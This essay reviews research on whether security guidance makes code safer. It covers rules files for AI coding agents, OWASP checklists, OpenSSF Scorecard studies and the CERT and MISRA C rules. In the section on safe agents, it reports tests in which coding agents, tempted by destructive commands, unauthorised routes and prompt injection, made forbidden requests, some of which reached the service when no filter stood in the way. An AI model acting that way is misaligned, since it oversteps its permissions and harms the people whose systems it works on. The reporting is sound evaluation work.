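Cisco released Project CodeGuard, a set of security rules for coding agents, in October 2025 and later donated it to the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI). In *Can Security Rules Make AI Generated Code Safer?*, Bartlett reports Cisco's own test of the rules. Two agents used the same model, GPT-5, but only one could look up CodeGuard's 22 rules. Over 2,717 requests, the agent with the rules had 264 scanner findings and the other had 415, a 36% reduction. Most snippets had no findings even without the rules, so the share with none rose only from about 90% to 93%.

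Cisco sensibly avoided the word "security" in the agent's instructions and referred to "coding guideline tools" instead, but the rules themselves still served as a reminder about security. The test had no comparison group that received a general reminder, so it cannot show what the 22 rules added. Cisco also did not check whether the code worked.

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF, 2025) published a guide to writing security instructions for code assistants and promised "fewer vulnerabilities making it into your codebase". The guide recommends concise, specific instructions. The Stack, a technology news site, highlighted its advice against telling a model to act as a security expert. Balter and Wheeler (2025), in *New OpenSSF Guidance on AI Code Assistant Instructions*, argue that models learned from a lot of insecure code and that their output depends heavily on the request. That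 is a good reason to expect the guide to help, but nobody appears to have published a test of it or of the free rule files from Secure Code Warrior, a training company. Help Net Security's *Free AI coding security rules now available on GitHub* quotes the company as saying it kept the rules concise.

The nearest substitute for direct evidence is *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings*, which tested an OWASP-based paragraph of fewer than 100 words on Claude Code with Opus 4.8 and Codex CLI with GPT-5.5. The paragraph's requirements included parameterized queries, strong password hashing and secure session cookies. Average findings per application fell from about 20 to between 13 and 14 with either agent. Most of the findings that disappeared concerned missing security headers, cookie settings and overly detailed default responses, so the drop of about a third does not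 imply an equal drop in risk. Serious findings in the agents' own code also fell, from 103 to 54. Nearly all the applications started, but the study did not test their features.

### Irrelevant rules and long lists

The agents in the OWASP experiment often built checklist items that were irrelevant to the application, which a human reviewer could have marked as such. Among 38 pairs of Node.js applications that needed no user accounts, 36 of the applications built with the security paragraph included a login or session package, compared with 17 of those built without it. The paragraph roughly doubled the number of outside packages that applications declared, and serious security warnings about packages rose from 198 to 344.

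Three packages accounted for all the warnings that came only from newly added packages. One was `bcrypt`, which agents installed to meet the password requirement. Alternatives such as `bcryptjs` do the same job without the build tools that caused the warnings. None of the 12 applications that used only such alternatives had serious package warnings, while all 67 that used at least one of the three packages did. The packages were not randomly assigned, and Claude Code wrote 11 of the 12 applications. Still, the comparison suggests that a checklist for models should name a library as well as a requirement.

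A rule that doesn't fit the task can also break the software. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026) gave four coding agents a 278-word rules file while they extended small web applications. One rule required a unique key with each request so that the program would handle repeated requests safely, for example by charging a payment sent twice only once. Another required the agents to implement exactly what the task specified. Codex CLI, running GPT-6.1 Sol, added the key requirement to functions whose tasks had not mentioned it, and its pass rate on hidden tests fell from 99% to 68%. The other three agents, including Claude Code with Opus 5.5, lost less than 2.5 percentage points. Codex CLI passed every test with a neutral file of similar length, so the loss came from the content of the rules rather than the presence of a file.

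Dhuri looked for eight kinds of flaw and found no real ones with or without the rules file, so the file could not have reduced them. The applications had only about 100 lines of code, and larger projects could give a different result. But if newer models no longer make the mistakes on a checklist, adding the checklist can only have drawbacks.

There is little evidence on whether models stop following long lists. In Farinha's BaxBench run with Opus 4.5, 27 of 28 programs cited individual requirements in their code, 468 times in total. For the requirements that Farinha could check by text search, the matching protection was present for 95% of citations. Models can evidently act on many items at once, though the citations do not show which items a model skipped. When agents looked up the requirements themselves, the result was so long that most agents read only part of it. Extra text can also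 make small models' code less safe. Gemma 3 4B wrote safe C++ code 87% of the time with a short list of three weaknesses and 57% of the time with the full descriptions.

Dhuri also tested whether rules lose their effect as work continues. Scanner flags per 100 new lines rose by 2.2 between the first and third steps, but the 95% confidence interval ran from slightly below zero to 5.0. All 31 flags that Dhuri checked in the finished code were false alarms, so this result is weak evidence about security. None of these experiments used close to all 202 items of OWASP's Secure Coding Practices.

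### Secure code and safe agents

All the results so far concern the code that a model writes. An agent can write flawless database queries and still delete the wrong database while it works. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* explains that a written rule does not itself block a command, a file change or a network request. The rule's effect depends on how the model responds to it.

Dhuri tested this kind of behaviour separately, with three of the agents. The temptations included a destructive administrator command, an unauthorised route to a service, and prompt injection, an attack that places instructions in text an AI system reads, such as a web page. Agents made forbidden requests in 3 of 45 runs without the rules file and 2 of 45 with it, and a filter outside the model blocked them all. These numbers are too small to show whether the file helped. An error in Dhuri's script put every run in this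 comparison behind the filter, so it is also unclear how often the agents would have succeeded without the filter. In 45 other runs, with a neutral file and no filter, forbidden requests reached the service seven times.

A rules file for a coding agent also stays with the project's source code. If a team uses a coding agent to build a customer service agent, the file can affect how secure the product's code is. The customer service agent does not read that file when it handles a refund, so any limits on its actions have to be built into the product.

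## Comparing teams that followed guidance with teams that did not

The experiments on reviewers and coding models ended before any product reached users. To see whether guidance makes deployed software safer, researchers have mostly compared teams or projects that already followed it with others that didn't. These comparisons use real products and sometimes years of data, but nobody assigned the guidance at random. A difference between the groups may come from the guidance, from something else about the teams, or from how hard people looked for flaws in each product.

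### 78 projects at one company

Šmarjov's study of the technology company that adopted the Secure Coding Practices checklist is the closest thing to a field test of an OWASP checklist. Since 2015, the company had run a private bug bounty programme that paid invited outside hackers for each vulnerability they reported. By the end of 2019, the hackers had sent 1,019 reports, 522 of them valid, and earned $366,100. They attacked the product that customers used and had no obvious way of knowing which teams had completed a checklist.

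From mid-2018, the company's developers built new features in temporary project teams. Šmarjov selected the 78 projects that concerned the web application from the 153 that had finished before 2020. He traced valid reports to the flawed feature and the project that had built it.

| | Checklist completed | No completed checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Projects | 45 | 33 |
| Projects with at least one reported vulnerability | 10 (22%) | 15 (45%) |
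| Reported vulnerabilities | 17 | 37 |
| Average per project | 0.38 | 1.12 |

(The vulnerability totals are worked out from the averages in Šmarjov's regression.)

Šmarjov writes that a valid report was 2.92 times as likely when a project had no checklist. This figure is a ratio of odds (15 to 18 without a checklist, 10 to 35 with one), like the headline figure in Braz and colleagues' experiment. The probability of a valid report was about twice as high without a checklist (45% against 22%).

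With so few projects, the estimate is very imprecise. The standard error of the log odds ratio is the square root of 1/15 + 1/18 + 1/10 + 1/35, or 0.50, which gives a 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio of about 1.1 to 7.8. Projects without a checklist may have had almost the same odds of a reported vulnerability as projects with one, or nearly eight times the odds. Pearson's chi-squared test gives p = 0.03, or about 0.05 with the continuity correction often applied to small tables.

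A single project could change the result. If one of the 15 flawed projects without a checklist had turned out to have no vulnerability, even the uncorrected p-value would have risen to 0.056. Such a mistake is possible because Šmarjov matched vulnerabilities to projects by hand and did not know the source code. He interviewed 11 project leads to check the matching, learned that some flaws dated from earlier prototypes, and went through every project again, but he acknowledges that errors may remain. He had already recorded which projects had a checklist, and he doesn't describe hiding this from himself or the leads while they matched the flaws to projects.

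### Severity, bounties and training

The checklist projects also had less severe vulnerabilities. On a scale from 1 (low) to 4 (critical), average severity was about 1.5 in the ten checklist projects with vulnerabilities and 2.6 in the 15 without a checklist. The eight projects for which the company paid the most for vulnerabilities all lacked a checklist. It paid $16,900 for those in one project, a third of its total for all 78 projects.

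Šmarjov reports p = 0.001 for severity and p = 0.013 for bounties. Both tests were one-tailed, so they checked for a difference in only one direction. Doubling the values for a two-tailed test gives 0.002 and 0.026, so both results remain statistically significant. The two findings are not independent, because the company pays more for severe flaws.

More than half of the hackers' reports had no severity level. Šmarjov and one of the company's security engineers assigned the missing levels and changed some of the existing ones. They did this before he matched the reports to projects, so the checklist is less likely to have influenced their judgement. A harder problem is that the severity test leaves out the 53 projects without a reported vulnerability. If the checklist prevented some flaws, the ten checklist projects that still had one are no longer a fair match for the 15 projects that had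 one without the checklist.

The company had also sent many developers to a training exercise in which teams defend a small network against attacks. Of the 50 projects whose lead had taken part, 12 (24%) had a reported vulnerability, compared with 13 of the 28 (46%) whose lead had not. The odds of a reported vulnerability were 2.74 times as high when the lead had not taken part (95% interval from just above 1 to 7.4), almost the same ratio as for the checklist. Leads' training was not significantly related to severity or bounties.

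In Šmarjov's regression on the number of vulnerabilities, each additional trained developer is associated with 0.58 more vulnerabilities, but a higher share of trained developers is associated with fewer. If everyone has had the training rather than nobody, the model predicts 0.3 fewer vulnerabilities for a team of four and 0.9 more for a team of six. The training is unlikely to have made large teams worse. The model has no separate variable for team size, so the number of trained developers probably stands in for it, and larger teams write more code, as Šmarjov suggests.

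The simple comparison of 45 projects with 33 also doesn't account for project size. If teams skipped the checklist more often on large projects, some of its apparent benefit would come from small projects being safer. But size probably isn't the main explanation. The checklist is associated with 0.74 fewer vulnerabilities when it is the only variable in the model, and 0.63 fewer when the model includes the training variables.

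### Would these projects have been safer anyway?

The company required the checklist, but 33 of the 78 projects had no completed copy, and Šmarjov does not explain why. A team that skips a compulsory form may also skip tests, or may be too rushed to do either. Šmarjov does mention related problems: developers volunteered for projects, they gained experience over the period, and the company changed its tools and organisation.

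Careful teams could account for the whole gap only if they were very different from the others. Suppose that careful teams left a reported vulnerability in 15% of their projects and other teams in 50%. If the checklist had no effect, careful teams would have to make up 80% of the projects with a checklist and only 14% of those without one to produce the observed rates. Carefulness alone seems unlikely to explain a difference that large, but chance and other biases could explain part of the gap.

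Šmarjov found no significant correlation between completing the checklist and attending the training. If careful people did both, the two would probably be correlated, so this is weak evidence against the careful-team explanation. However, 78 projects are too few to rule out a moderate correlation, and managers may have decided who went to the training.

Time is at least as serious a problem, because the hackers had more than a year to find flaws in a project that finished in late 2018 but only a few weeks for one that finished in December 2019. Suppose they had a 5% chance each month of finding a first vulnerability in any project, with or without a checklist. They would have found one in 46% of projects after 12 months (1 − 0.95¹²) and in 23% after 5 months. These invented numbers nearly reproduce the real gap without any effect from the checklist.

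The example works only if the projects without a checklist were seven months older on average, which is a large difference in a period of about a year and a half. A smaller difference is quite plausible, because the company introduced the checklist during 2018 and teams may have taken time to get used to it. Šmarjov had every project's end date but did not adjust for it or report the dates by group. Counting vulnerabilities per month of exposure would have been a simple improvement.

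Šmarjov did not verify the answers, but he removed some obviously bad forms. He threw out four empty ones. When a form had unanswered categories, or "done" beside every item, he contacted the person responsible and removed the form if they confirmed they had filled it in wrongly. He doesn't say whether the projects behind the removed forms left the study or joined the group without a checklist. If they joined that group, he moved some of the least careful checklist users into the comparison group, which would make the checklist look better than it was.

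It is also unclear when the teams filled in the forms. Šmarjov had expected the checklist to remind people about security periodically while they wrote code. But the company required it only before the handover to the maintenance team, when most of the code was presumably finished. A form completed at that stage can still help if someone fixes the problems it reveals, but the study has no record of such fixes.

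Comparing the teams by type of flaw could have separated the checklist's effect from that of general carefulness. A careful team should have fewer flaws of every kind, whereas a checklist should mostly reduce the kinds it covers well. Of all the valid reports, 37% concerned access control, which the checklist covers at length, and 31% concerned cross-site scripting, where it has only three items on the main defence. Šmarjov leaves this question to later research. The study makes it more likely that the checklist helps, particularly because the severity results also suggest a benefit, but it doesn't show how large the benefit is.

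Surgery has a better-studied example of the difference between completing a form and changing what people do. In 2009 Haynes and colleagues studied the World Health Organization's 19-item surgical checklist in eight hospitals in different countries. After the hospitals introduced it, deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8% of patients and complications from 11% to 7%. The Canadian province of Ontario then required its hospitals to report publicly on their use of a surgical checklist. Urbach and colleagues (2014) compared results at 101 of these hospitals before and after they adopted one. The hospitals reported using it in nearly all operations, but deaths fell only from 0.71% to 0.65%, which could be chance, and complications barely changed. One possible explanation is that the eight hospitals introduced the checklist in an organised way, with training and local leaders, while a mandate can produce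 completed forms without any of that. But Ontario's hospitals also had fewer deaths to prevent, and the 2009 study had no comparison hospitals, so some of its improvement may have had other causes. Still, a software company that makes a checklist compulsory and counts the completed forms is more like Ontario than the eight hospitals.

### App developers and start-ups

*From Needs to Actions to Secure Apps?* (Weir, Hermann and Fahl, 2020) covers many companies instead of one. The researchers emailed 55,000 developers with Android apps on Google Play and got usable answers from about 330. They asked about five practices that security guidance commonly recommends: assessing threats as a team, keeping components up to date, static analysis, security code review and penetration testing, in which specialists try to break in. They then downloaded the respondents' apps where they could and ran automatic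 scanners on them.

Fewer than half of the respondents had used any of the five practices. Those who used more of them also tended to report more frequent security updates, with a correlation of 0.41 (where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). Respondents reported both their own practices and their own update frequency, so anyone who wanted to look conscientious could have inflated both. The scans are a more independent measure. In the table below, a positive correlation would mean that apps had fewer issues when developers used more practices or had more support.

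| What the scanners looked for | Use of the five practices | Support from security experts or enthusiasts |
|---|---|---|
| Misused cryptography | −0.13 | −0.17 |
| Possible leaks of private data | 0.02 | −0.09 |
| Insecure connections | −0.08 | −0.14 |

No practice score was significantly associated with fewer security issues in the apps. The only significant result was that apps had more cryptography issues when a security expert, or a colleague with a special interest in security, was involved (p = 0.016, just under the researchers' threshold of 0.017). The p-values imply that each comparison covered roughly 200 apps or more. With that many apps, the most favourable correlation for the five practices is unlikely to be above about 0.16. The study is therefore evidence against a strong relationship between the practices and these scanner results.

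But the scanner results are a poor measure of security. Weir and colleagues think it unlikely that experts create cryptography issues. They suggest that experts persuade teams to use more cryptography, which gives the scanner more code to flag. An app that saves passwords as plain text can get a perfect cryptography score because it has no cryptographic code to flag. In the password experiments, students who stored passwords this way would have passed such a scan, while those who tried to protect them might have failed.

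Another problem is that the scanners could not separate developers' own code from library code, which makes up most of an app. If the issues mostly came from libraries, a team could review every line of its own code and hardly change its score. The researchers also asked about each developer's most frequently updated app, which was not always the one they scanned. Mismatches like this push a correlation towards zero even when a real effect exists.

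The teams also had different needs. Developers who considered security and privacy more important for their app used more of the practices, with a correlation of 0.37. A banking app probably needs more complicated security code than a torch app, which gives a scanner more places to find problems. Medical researchers call this confounding by indication. People who take a medicine are often sicker than people who don't, because illness is why they take it. This bias works in the opposite direction from the careful-team problem and can make effective guidance look ineffective.

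A much smaller study, *OWASP Top 10 – Do Startups Care?* (Søhoel, Jaatun and Boyd, 2018), directly tested five start-ups that offered online services for the Top 10 risks. According to Šmarjov, the study found fewer vulnerabilities at the companies that knew the Top 10 best. The related master's thesis, *OWASP top ten* (2018), reports that two of the five were familiar with OWASP and had taken some measures against the listed risks, though not systematically. The other three seemed to care very little about security.

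Even a perfect result would prove little with five companies. There are ten ways to choose two companies out of five, so the two that knew OWASP would have a one in ten chance of being the safest by luck alone. The other three companies' lack of concern about security could also explain both why they didn't know the list and why they had more flaws. To separate the effect of knowing the list from the effect of caring about security, a study would need companies that cared about security but had never come across OWASP. Case studies of a single company offer no comparison at all. Koppel (2021), in *Securing Software Supply-Chain using OWASP Application Security Verification Standard*, applied the ASVS to one firm's accounting software and judged it helpful against most common supply-chain attacks.

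### When more reported vulnerabilities mean more searching

Open-source software offers far larger samples. OpenSSF's Scorecard automatically scores the security practices of a GitHub project from 0 to 10, checking for things like a published security policy and signs that someone reviews each change. This comes closer to measuring adherence than a survey does, because it doesn't rely on the project owner's own account.

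*Do Software Security Practices Yield Fewer Vulnerabilities?* (Zahan, Shohan and colleagues, 2022) compared these scores with vulnerability reports for 2,422 packages, which are pieces of ready-made code that other programs reuse. Each additional point was associated with 0.5 more reported vulnerabilities, although the researchers had expected packages with better practices to have fewer. The score explained only 4% of the variation, so it was a poor predictor.

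The researchers started with almost 960,000 packages but kept only those with at least one reported vulnerability, about one in 400. This would have excluded any package that good practices had kept free of reported vulnerabilities. The scores described each project at one moment, while the vulnerabilities had accumulated over its lifetime, so a project that tightened its practices after a bad year would have a high score and a long list of reports. Some scores were also wrong, because the version of Scorecard the researchers used gave full marks on several checks to projects that had nothing to inspect.

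Zahan and colleagues suggest that the packages with better practices may also have been more popular, so more people tested and attacked them. The average package in their sample had 72 million downloads in a year. They did not control for popularity, and they call for more research. *DCI* (2026), a review of tools for judging open-source software, repeats the 0.5 figure and treats popularity as the established explanation, though the original study only suggested it.

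The number of vulnerabilities reported in a project depends on how many flaws it has and what share of them people find and report. Suppose one project has 100 flaws and outsiders report 5% of them, while a more careful project has 50 flaws and outsiders report 20%. The careful project gets twice as many reports (10 against 5) even though it has half as many flaws. Epidemiologists call this detection bias. The share that becomes public can be tiny. Zahan and colleagues cite research on OpenMRS, an open-source medical records system, in which researchers using five methods found 1,047 vulnerabilities when the CVE catalogue listed 11.

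Some security practices are meant to increase the number of vulnerability reports. A security policy gives outsiders a place to send reports, and code review can uncover old flaws as well as stop new ones. A project that adopts both may look worse for a while even as it gets safer. A project may have no reports because its security is excellent or because nobody has looked for flaws.

*Prioritizing Security Practice Adoption* (Zahan and Williams, 2025), a much larger follow-up, found the reverse, that projects with higher scores had fewer open vulnerabilities. It covered 146,951 projects from npm, the main collection of JavaScript packages, including projects with no known vulnerabilities. It counted only vulnerabilities that were still open, either in the project itself or in the packages it depends on, and adjusted for the project's age, size, downloads, contributors and number of direct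 dependencies. The result held when Zahan and Williams paired high-scoring projects with similar low-scoring ones.

Part of this result may be circular. One of Scorecard's checks is whether a project has open vulnerabilities, and Zahan and Williams took their vulnerability counts from that same check. They describe the overall score as an average of all the checks and don't mention removing this one. By the weights in the 2022 study, the vulnerability check makes up about 13% of the score of a typical npm project, for which several other checks are inconclusive. Going from ten open vulnerabilities to none would raise the overall score by about 1.3 points even if the developers changed nothing else, which is a large increase given that 90% of the projects score 3.6 or less.

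The results for individual practices avoid the circularity, but they may still reflect other differences between projects. Projects that declared a software licence had fewer open vulnerabilities, even after the researchers matched them with similar projects. A licence sets out who may copy and use the code, so it can't fix a security flaw. Developers who remember to add one are probably also more careful with the rest of their project. If matching didn't remove this difference in care for licences, it may not have done so for practices that could plausibly improve security, such as restricting who can change the main version of the code. Zahan and Williams acknowledge that unmeasured differences in resources, expertise and security culture could affect their results.

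Of the five practices the researchers tested this way, only code review was associated with more open vulnerabilities. They suggest that review helps detect them, which is possible. But many of these vulnerabilities are in other people's packages, and a public database lists them whether or not the project reviews its own changes. For those, the better explanation may be something the matching didn't account for, such as indirect dependencies.

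The results on repairs are also mixed. In the regression, projects with higher scores replaced vulnerable dependencies sooner. In the matched comparison, they took about 75 days longer, where the average was nearly three years. High scores were associated with faster repairs among larger, newer and more popular projects, but with slower repairs among smaller and older ones.

Having few dependencies can also make projects with weak practices look good. *AgOSS* (2026) examined 66 open-source projects used in agriculture. Those written for farming had a median Scorecard score of 3.3, compared with 5.2 for the general-purpose ones, yet they had fewer vulnerabilities. They also relied on fewer outside packages, and the number of vulnerabilities per package did not differ between the groups.

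Šmarjov's much smaller study is less vulnerable to these problems. All 78 projects were part of one web application, and the same pool of hackers could attack them for the same rewards. The hackers may still have spent more time on some features, but a team could not attract more reports just by having a more popular product.

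## What source-code studies show about the CERT and MISRA rules

Researchers who study source code can check whether the lines that break a rule are the ones later found to be faulty, whereas Šmarjov could see only whether a team had filled in a form.

The best evidence of this kind concerns MISRA C, a set of rules that restricts programmers to a safer subset of C. The Motor Industry Software Reliability Association, a group of British car companies, first published it in 1998, and other industries have since adopted it. The CERT rules are newer and focus more directly on security. The Software Engineering Institute has tested programs against them, but there is less evidence on whether violations lead to faults.

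### How a CERT rule is built

A CERT rule begins with an identifier and a title, such as "STR30-C. Do not attempt to modify string literals". STR stands for strings and the final C for the language. Numbers from 30 upwards mark rules, while lower numbers mark recommendations, which are optional. After a short explanation come code that breaks the rule and code that obeys it. SEI CERT's *Source Code Analysis Laboratory (SCALe)* (2012) has this non-compliant example:

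`char *p = "string literal"; p[0] = 'S';`

The first statement points `p` at a piece of text stored in the program, and the second tries to change its first letter. The C language does not define what happens next. The program may crash, or it may seem to work until someone compiles it differently. The compliant solution makes a copy that the program is free to change:

`char a[] = "string literal"; a[0] = 'S';`

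A rule can also list exceptions, which are circumstances in which breaking it is safe. Finally, it has a risk score, which is traditionally the product of three ratings:

| Rating | Severity | Likelihood of an exploitable flaw | Remediation cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Crash or denial of service | Unlikely | High: people must find and fix violations |
| 2 | Corrupted or leaked data | Probable | Medium: a tool finds them, people fix them |
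| 3 | Attacker can run any code | Likely | Low: a tool finds and fixes them |

A rule rated 3, 2 and 2 scores 12. Scores from 12 to 27 put a rule in Level 1, and a team with a lot of old code might repair violations of Level 1 rules first. Level 2 covers scores from 6 to 9, and Level 3 covers scores from 1 to 4. The standard is written on the assumption that programmers will follow every rule in new code.

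The current edition keeps the multiplication and the levels but changes the cost rating. SEI CERT, the part of the Institute that maintains the rules, now bases that rating on whether a tool can detect violations accurately and whether a tool can repair them without breaking the code, even when the alert is a false alarm. A rule gets 1 if neither is possible, 2 if one is and 3 if both are. The likelihood rating is still a judgement rather than a measurement of how readily a violation leads to an exploitable flaw.

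### How SCALe tests a program

The Source Code Analysis Laboratory (SCALe) is the Institute's service for testing whether a program conforms to the CERT rules. Seacord, Dormann and colleagues (2010) describe the process in *Source Code Analysis Laboratory (SCALe) for Energy Delivery Systems*. A developer, perhaps because a customer requires conformance, submits source code that compiles. Analysts run several static analysis tools on it, read some of the code themselves and, where possible, test the running program. They then group similar tool warnings, or flags, and decide which are real violations.

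Reviewers judge every flag in a group of 50 or fewer and a random sample of a larger group, usually up to 200 flags. If every flag they check is a false alarm, they dismiss the group. One real violation shows that the program has broken the rule, so they normally stop there. This saves a lot of work but can miss rare violations. With a sample of 200, a group of 3,600 flags that included 36 real violations would have about a one in eight chance of being dismissed.

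Judging a flag takes considerable skill. Four trainee analysts judged 60 flags and agreed with the experts on between 57% and 75% of them, compared with about 50% expected from coin flips. Two of the trainees confused a harmless instruction for printing a number with a well-known security risk. Seacord and colleagues conclude that analysts need special training to give accurate or consistent results.

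The developer has 180 days before a final test to repair the violations or to request deviations for those it can show are safe. A certificate means that the analysts found no violations in that version of the product, apart from approved deviations. Any later change voids the certificate, unless it is a necessary patch that adds no features and breaks no rule.

The 2010 report covers two energy control systems. *Improving the Automated Detection and Analysis of Secure Coding Violations* (Plakosh, Seacord and colleagues, 2014) adds two C programs and two small Java programs.

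| Code tested | Flags | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Energy system A (2010) | 5,275 | 34 confirmed violations of 15 rules; 2,456 flags not judged |
| Energy system B (2010) | 9,707 | Some violations confirmed; analysis unfinished |
| Two C programs, 169,000 lines in total (2014) | 1,721 judged, for 15 rules | 137 confirmed violations |
| Two Java programs, 9,600 lines in total (2014) | Total not reported | Flags for 27 rules, 7 of which appeared in both programs |

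Neither report describes a system that passed on its first attempt. System A failed, system B already had confirmed violations, and the 2014 report gives no pass or fail results. The totals understate the number of violations, because the analysts usually stopped at the first one they confirmed for each rule. Comparing the quality of the programs by these totals would therefore be a mistake.

One rule, INT31-C, accounted for 68% of the flags in system A and 78% in system B. It covers conversions between integer types that can lose or change a value. Analysts judged 1,999 of system A's INT31-C flags and found no real violations.

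The tools also miss violations. In the 2014 C programs, the most sensitive tool found 59% of the violations it should have found, but only 4.4% of its flags were correct. The 59% is probably too high, because Plakosh and colleagues could count a miss only when another tool had caught the violation. Together, the tools could check 81 of the 129 C rules and 67 of the 156 Java rules. For the other rules, people have to read the code to establish that it conforms.

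### Do violations predict faults?

A tool can flag code that obeys the rule, and SCALe's analysts try to remove these false alarms. A tool can also correctly flag a violation that does no harm, and the main studies of MISRA C are about this second problem.

*Language subsetting in an industrial context* (Hatton, 2005) applied the 1998 and 2004 editions of MISRA C to seven commercial programs, including a racing car control system. Hatton estimated that the 1998 edition produced about 50 harmless warnings for every real fault, and the 2004 edition about 35. For example, the 2004 edition forbids `float32 = 1.5;` because C treats 1.5 as a higher-precision number and has to convert it, but the conversion is safe here.

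Hatton did not check which warnings pointed to faults in the seven programs. The estimate assumes that the programs had a typical 8 detectable faults per 1,000 lines and that the rules caught all of them, which favors MISRA. But it also counts a warning as harmless if nobody had yet measured a link between the rule and failures, and some of those rules may have been useful. Hatton had also published a competing set of rules.

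Boogerd and Moonen (2008), in *Assessing the Value of Coding Standards*, used a project's history to find which rule violations were near real faults. They studied 91,000 lines of C code from NXP, a chip company, for a device that lets phones receive television. The team had not used a coding standard, so nobody had cleaned up the violations. They followed each violation through 214 versions and recorded a match if a developer changed or deleted its line while fixing a reported fault.

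About 6% of the MISRA violations were on lines involved in a fix, compared with 17% of all lines in the project's history. Code that broke MISRA rules was therefore less likely than other code to need a fix. However, the method misses some faults, such as those fixed by adding a forgotten check, because no existing line changes.

The tools found violations of 72 of the 141 rules. Boogerd and Moonen report that 9 of these rules predicted faulty lines better than chance and that 29 never matched a fault. But 24 of the 29 had fewer than 20 violations, too few to show that a rule is useless. Four of the 9 successful rules had only two violations each, one of which matched a fault. Two lines picked at random would include at least one match 31% of the time (1 − 0.83²). These four rules passed the significance test only because it counted ties between a rule and random selection in the rule's favor.

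The strongest evidence was for rule 14.2, which forbids statements that do nothing. Hatton's example is `c == d;`, which compares two values and discards the result, written by a programmer who meant `c = d;`. In the NXP project, 26% of the 258 violations of this rule matched a fix.

The result did not hold up in a larger project at the same company. In *Evaluating the Relation Between Coding Standard Violations and Faults*, Boogerd and Moonen (2009) repeated the analysis on about 40 releases of a television component. In the files that developers had changed, only 2% of the violations of rule 14.2 matched a fix. Ten of 88 rules did predict faulty lines, and this list is more reliable than the first because several of its rules had dozens of matches. Boogerd and Moonen say the two lists share only rule 8.1, which requires programmers to declare functions properly before using them, although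 their tables also put rule 12.13 on both. Two random lists of this length would share about one rule.

A match also does not prove that the violation caused the fault. The television component had about 183,000 violations of Rule 2.2, which forbids comments that begin with two slashes, and 755 of them matched a fix. Comments don't affect how a program runs, so these matches must be coincidences. Comparing whole versions of a program is even less reliable. In the 2008 project, the number of violations rose and fell with the number of open faults for 40 rules, but only 7 of those were among the 9 rules that seemed to predict faulty lines.

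There is a little similar evidence for CERT. Seacord and colleagues searched four open-source programs for violations of ARR01-C, a recommendation against a common mistake in measuring an array's size. They flagged 271 places in the code, and 57 were bugs. The share was 50% in Firefox and 8% in the Linux kernel. As with MISRA, how much a violation matters seems to depend heavily on the project.

### How fixing a violation can add a fault

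Fixing harmless violations wastes time and can also introduce bugs, because any change to a program can break something. Under MISRA rule 14.7, for instance, a function should have a single exit. Suppose that a function returns immediately when a user lacks permission. To comply, a programmer replaces the early return with a variable that the function returns at the end, but forgets to skip the lines in between. The function now obeys the rule but carries out the forbidden action, a vulnerability that the original code did not have.

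Hatton quantified this objection using research by Adams (1984), in which about 15% of fault corrections introduced a new fault. At Hatton's rate for the 2004 edition, 1,000 lines of code produce 8 warnings about real faults and 280 harmless ones. If a programmer changes the code in response to all 288, and 15% of the changes introduce a fault, the changes remove 8 faults and add 43. In general, fixing every warning reduces the number of faults only if the share of warnings that are real (here 2.8%) exceeds the share of fixes that introduce a fault (here 15%). Boogerd and Moonen made a similar comparison in their 2008 study, and 61 of the 72 rules fell below the threshold.

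The 15% figure is probably much too high for many of these changes, because it comes from repairs of real faults, which are often complicated. Another of the rules that caused the most warnings in Hatton's data requires braces around the body of every `if` and `while`, and an automatic formatter can add those with almost no risk. Restructuring a function to give it a single exit is much riskier, so Hatton's conclusion would be stronger with a separate failure rate for each kind of change.

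The objection also applies mainly to existing code, because programmers who follow a rule from the start have no violations to repair later. A team with old code can choose its rules instead of enforcing them all. Boogerd and Moonen (2009) suggest starting with a small set that suits the project and adding rules that turn out to predict its faults. This makes sense for a long-lived product, but a new project has no fault history to learn from.

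*The MISRA C Coding Standard and its Role in the Development* (2018) argues that critics misunderstand the purpose of the rules, which is to prevent errors, not to find bugs. On this view, a rule identifies something dangerous that a programmer may do only if it is necessary, safe and easy to justify to a colleague. Programmers can therefore document a harmless violation and leave the code alone. Hatton criticizes teams that enforce the whole standard without allowing such deviations, so the two positions are closer than they first appear.

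SCALe also allows deviations, but Seacord and colleagues say developers should use them infrequently, because fixing an error is almost always easier than proving it harmless. They may be right that fixing is easier, but it is not always safer.

Better tools also weaken the objection, because programmers then make fewer unnecessary changes. In the 2014 C programs, only 76 of the 1,374 INT31-C flags that analysts judged were real violations, or 5.5%. At that rate, a programmer who changed the code at every flag would fail Hatton's test if 15% of the changes went wrong. But accuracy varied widely between tools. When one compiler flagged a line and a certain other tool did not, the flag was right about 72% of the time. When only the noisiest tool flagged a line, it was right about 3% of the time. These rates come from two programs and may not hold elsewhere, but they show how much a team could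 gain by checking which tool to trust for each rule.

AI models could reduce the work of making repairs. In *Comparative Analysis of the Code Generated by Popular Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2025), researchers asked chatbots to fix violations of named MISRA C++ rules. ChatGPT fixed every violation of two rules. Meta AI identified only 4 of 21 violations of one of those rules, and Microsoft Copilot fixed 1 of 7 violations of a third rule. Current models should do better. But Hatton's arithmetic depends on how often a repair changes what the program does, which these counts don't measure.

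### From rule violations to vulnerabilities

The MISRA studies counted faults of every kind, most of which an attacker probably couldn't exploit. To test whether the CERT rules improve security, researchers would need to link rule violations to vulnerabilities.

Individual cases show that breaking a rule can lead to a vulnerability. Seacord and colleagues trace one of the vulnerabilities used by Stuxnet, the worm that attacked industrial control systems, to code that broke ARR30-C, the rule against reaching outside an array. SEI CERT also labels entries in its vulnerability database with the rule that the code broke. It can do this only when its analysts can see the source code, so it describes the links as "somewhat sparsely populated". Because these cases start from a known vulnerability, they cannot show how many violations are harmless.

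In October 2007, *CERT Fortifies Code Analysis* reported that JPCERT, Japan's computer emergency response centre, would systematically evaluate how effective the rules were, using a tool from Fortify, a code analysis company. The plan, set before the evaluation, was to have a report by spring 2008 demonstrating that the rules helped developers write more secure code. The report does not seem to have appeared. In December 2010, Seacord and colleagues wrote that software following the rules was likely to be more secure, but that no study had yet proved or disproved this.

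The later SCALe report did not test the claim either. None of these CERT or MISRA studies measured vulnerabilities before and after a team adopted the rules. SEI CERT says that Cisco adopted the C rules as a baseline for its products in October 2011, so someone with access to Cisco's records could compare the vulnerabilities in code written before and after that date. The comparison would have to allow for other changes, such as better testing or a move to memory-safe languages, which automatically prevent many of the errors the rules target.

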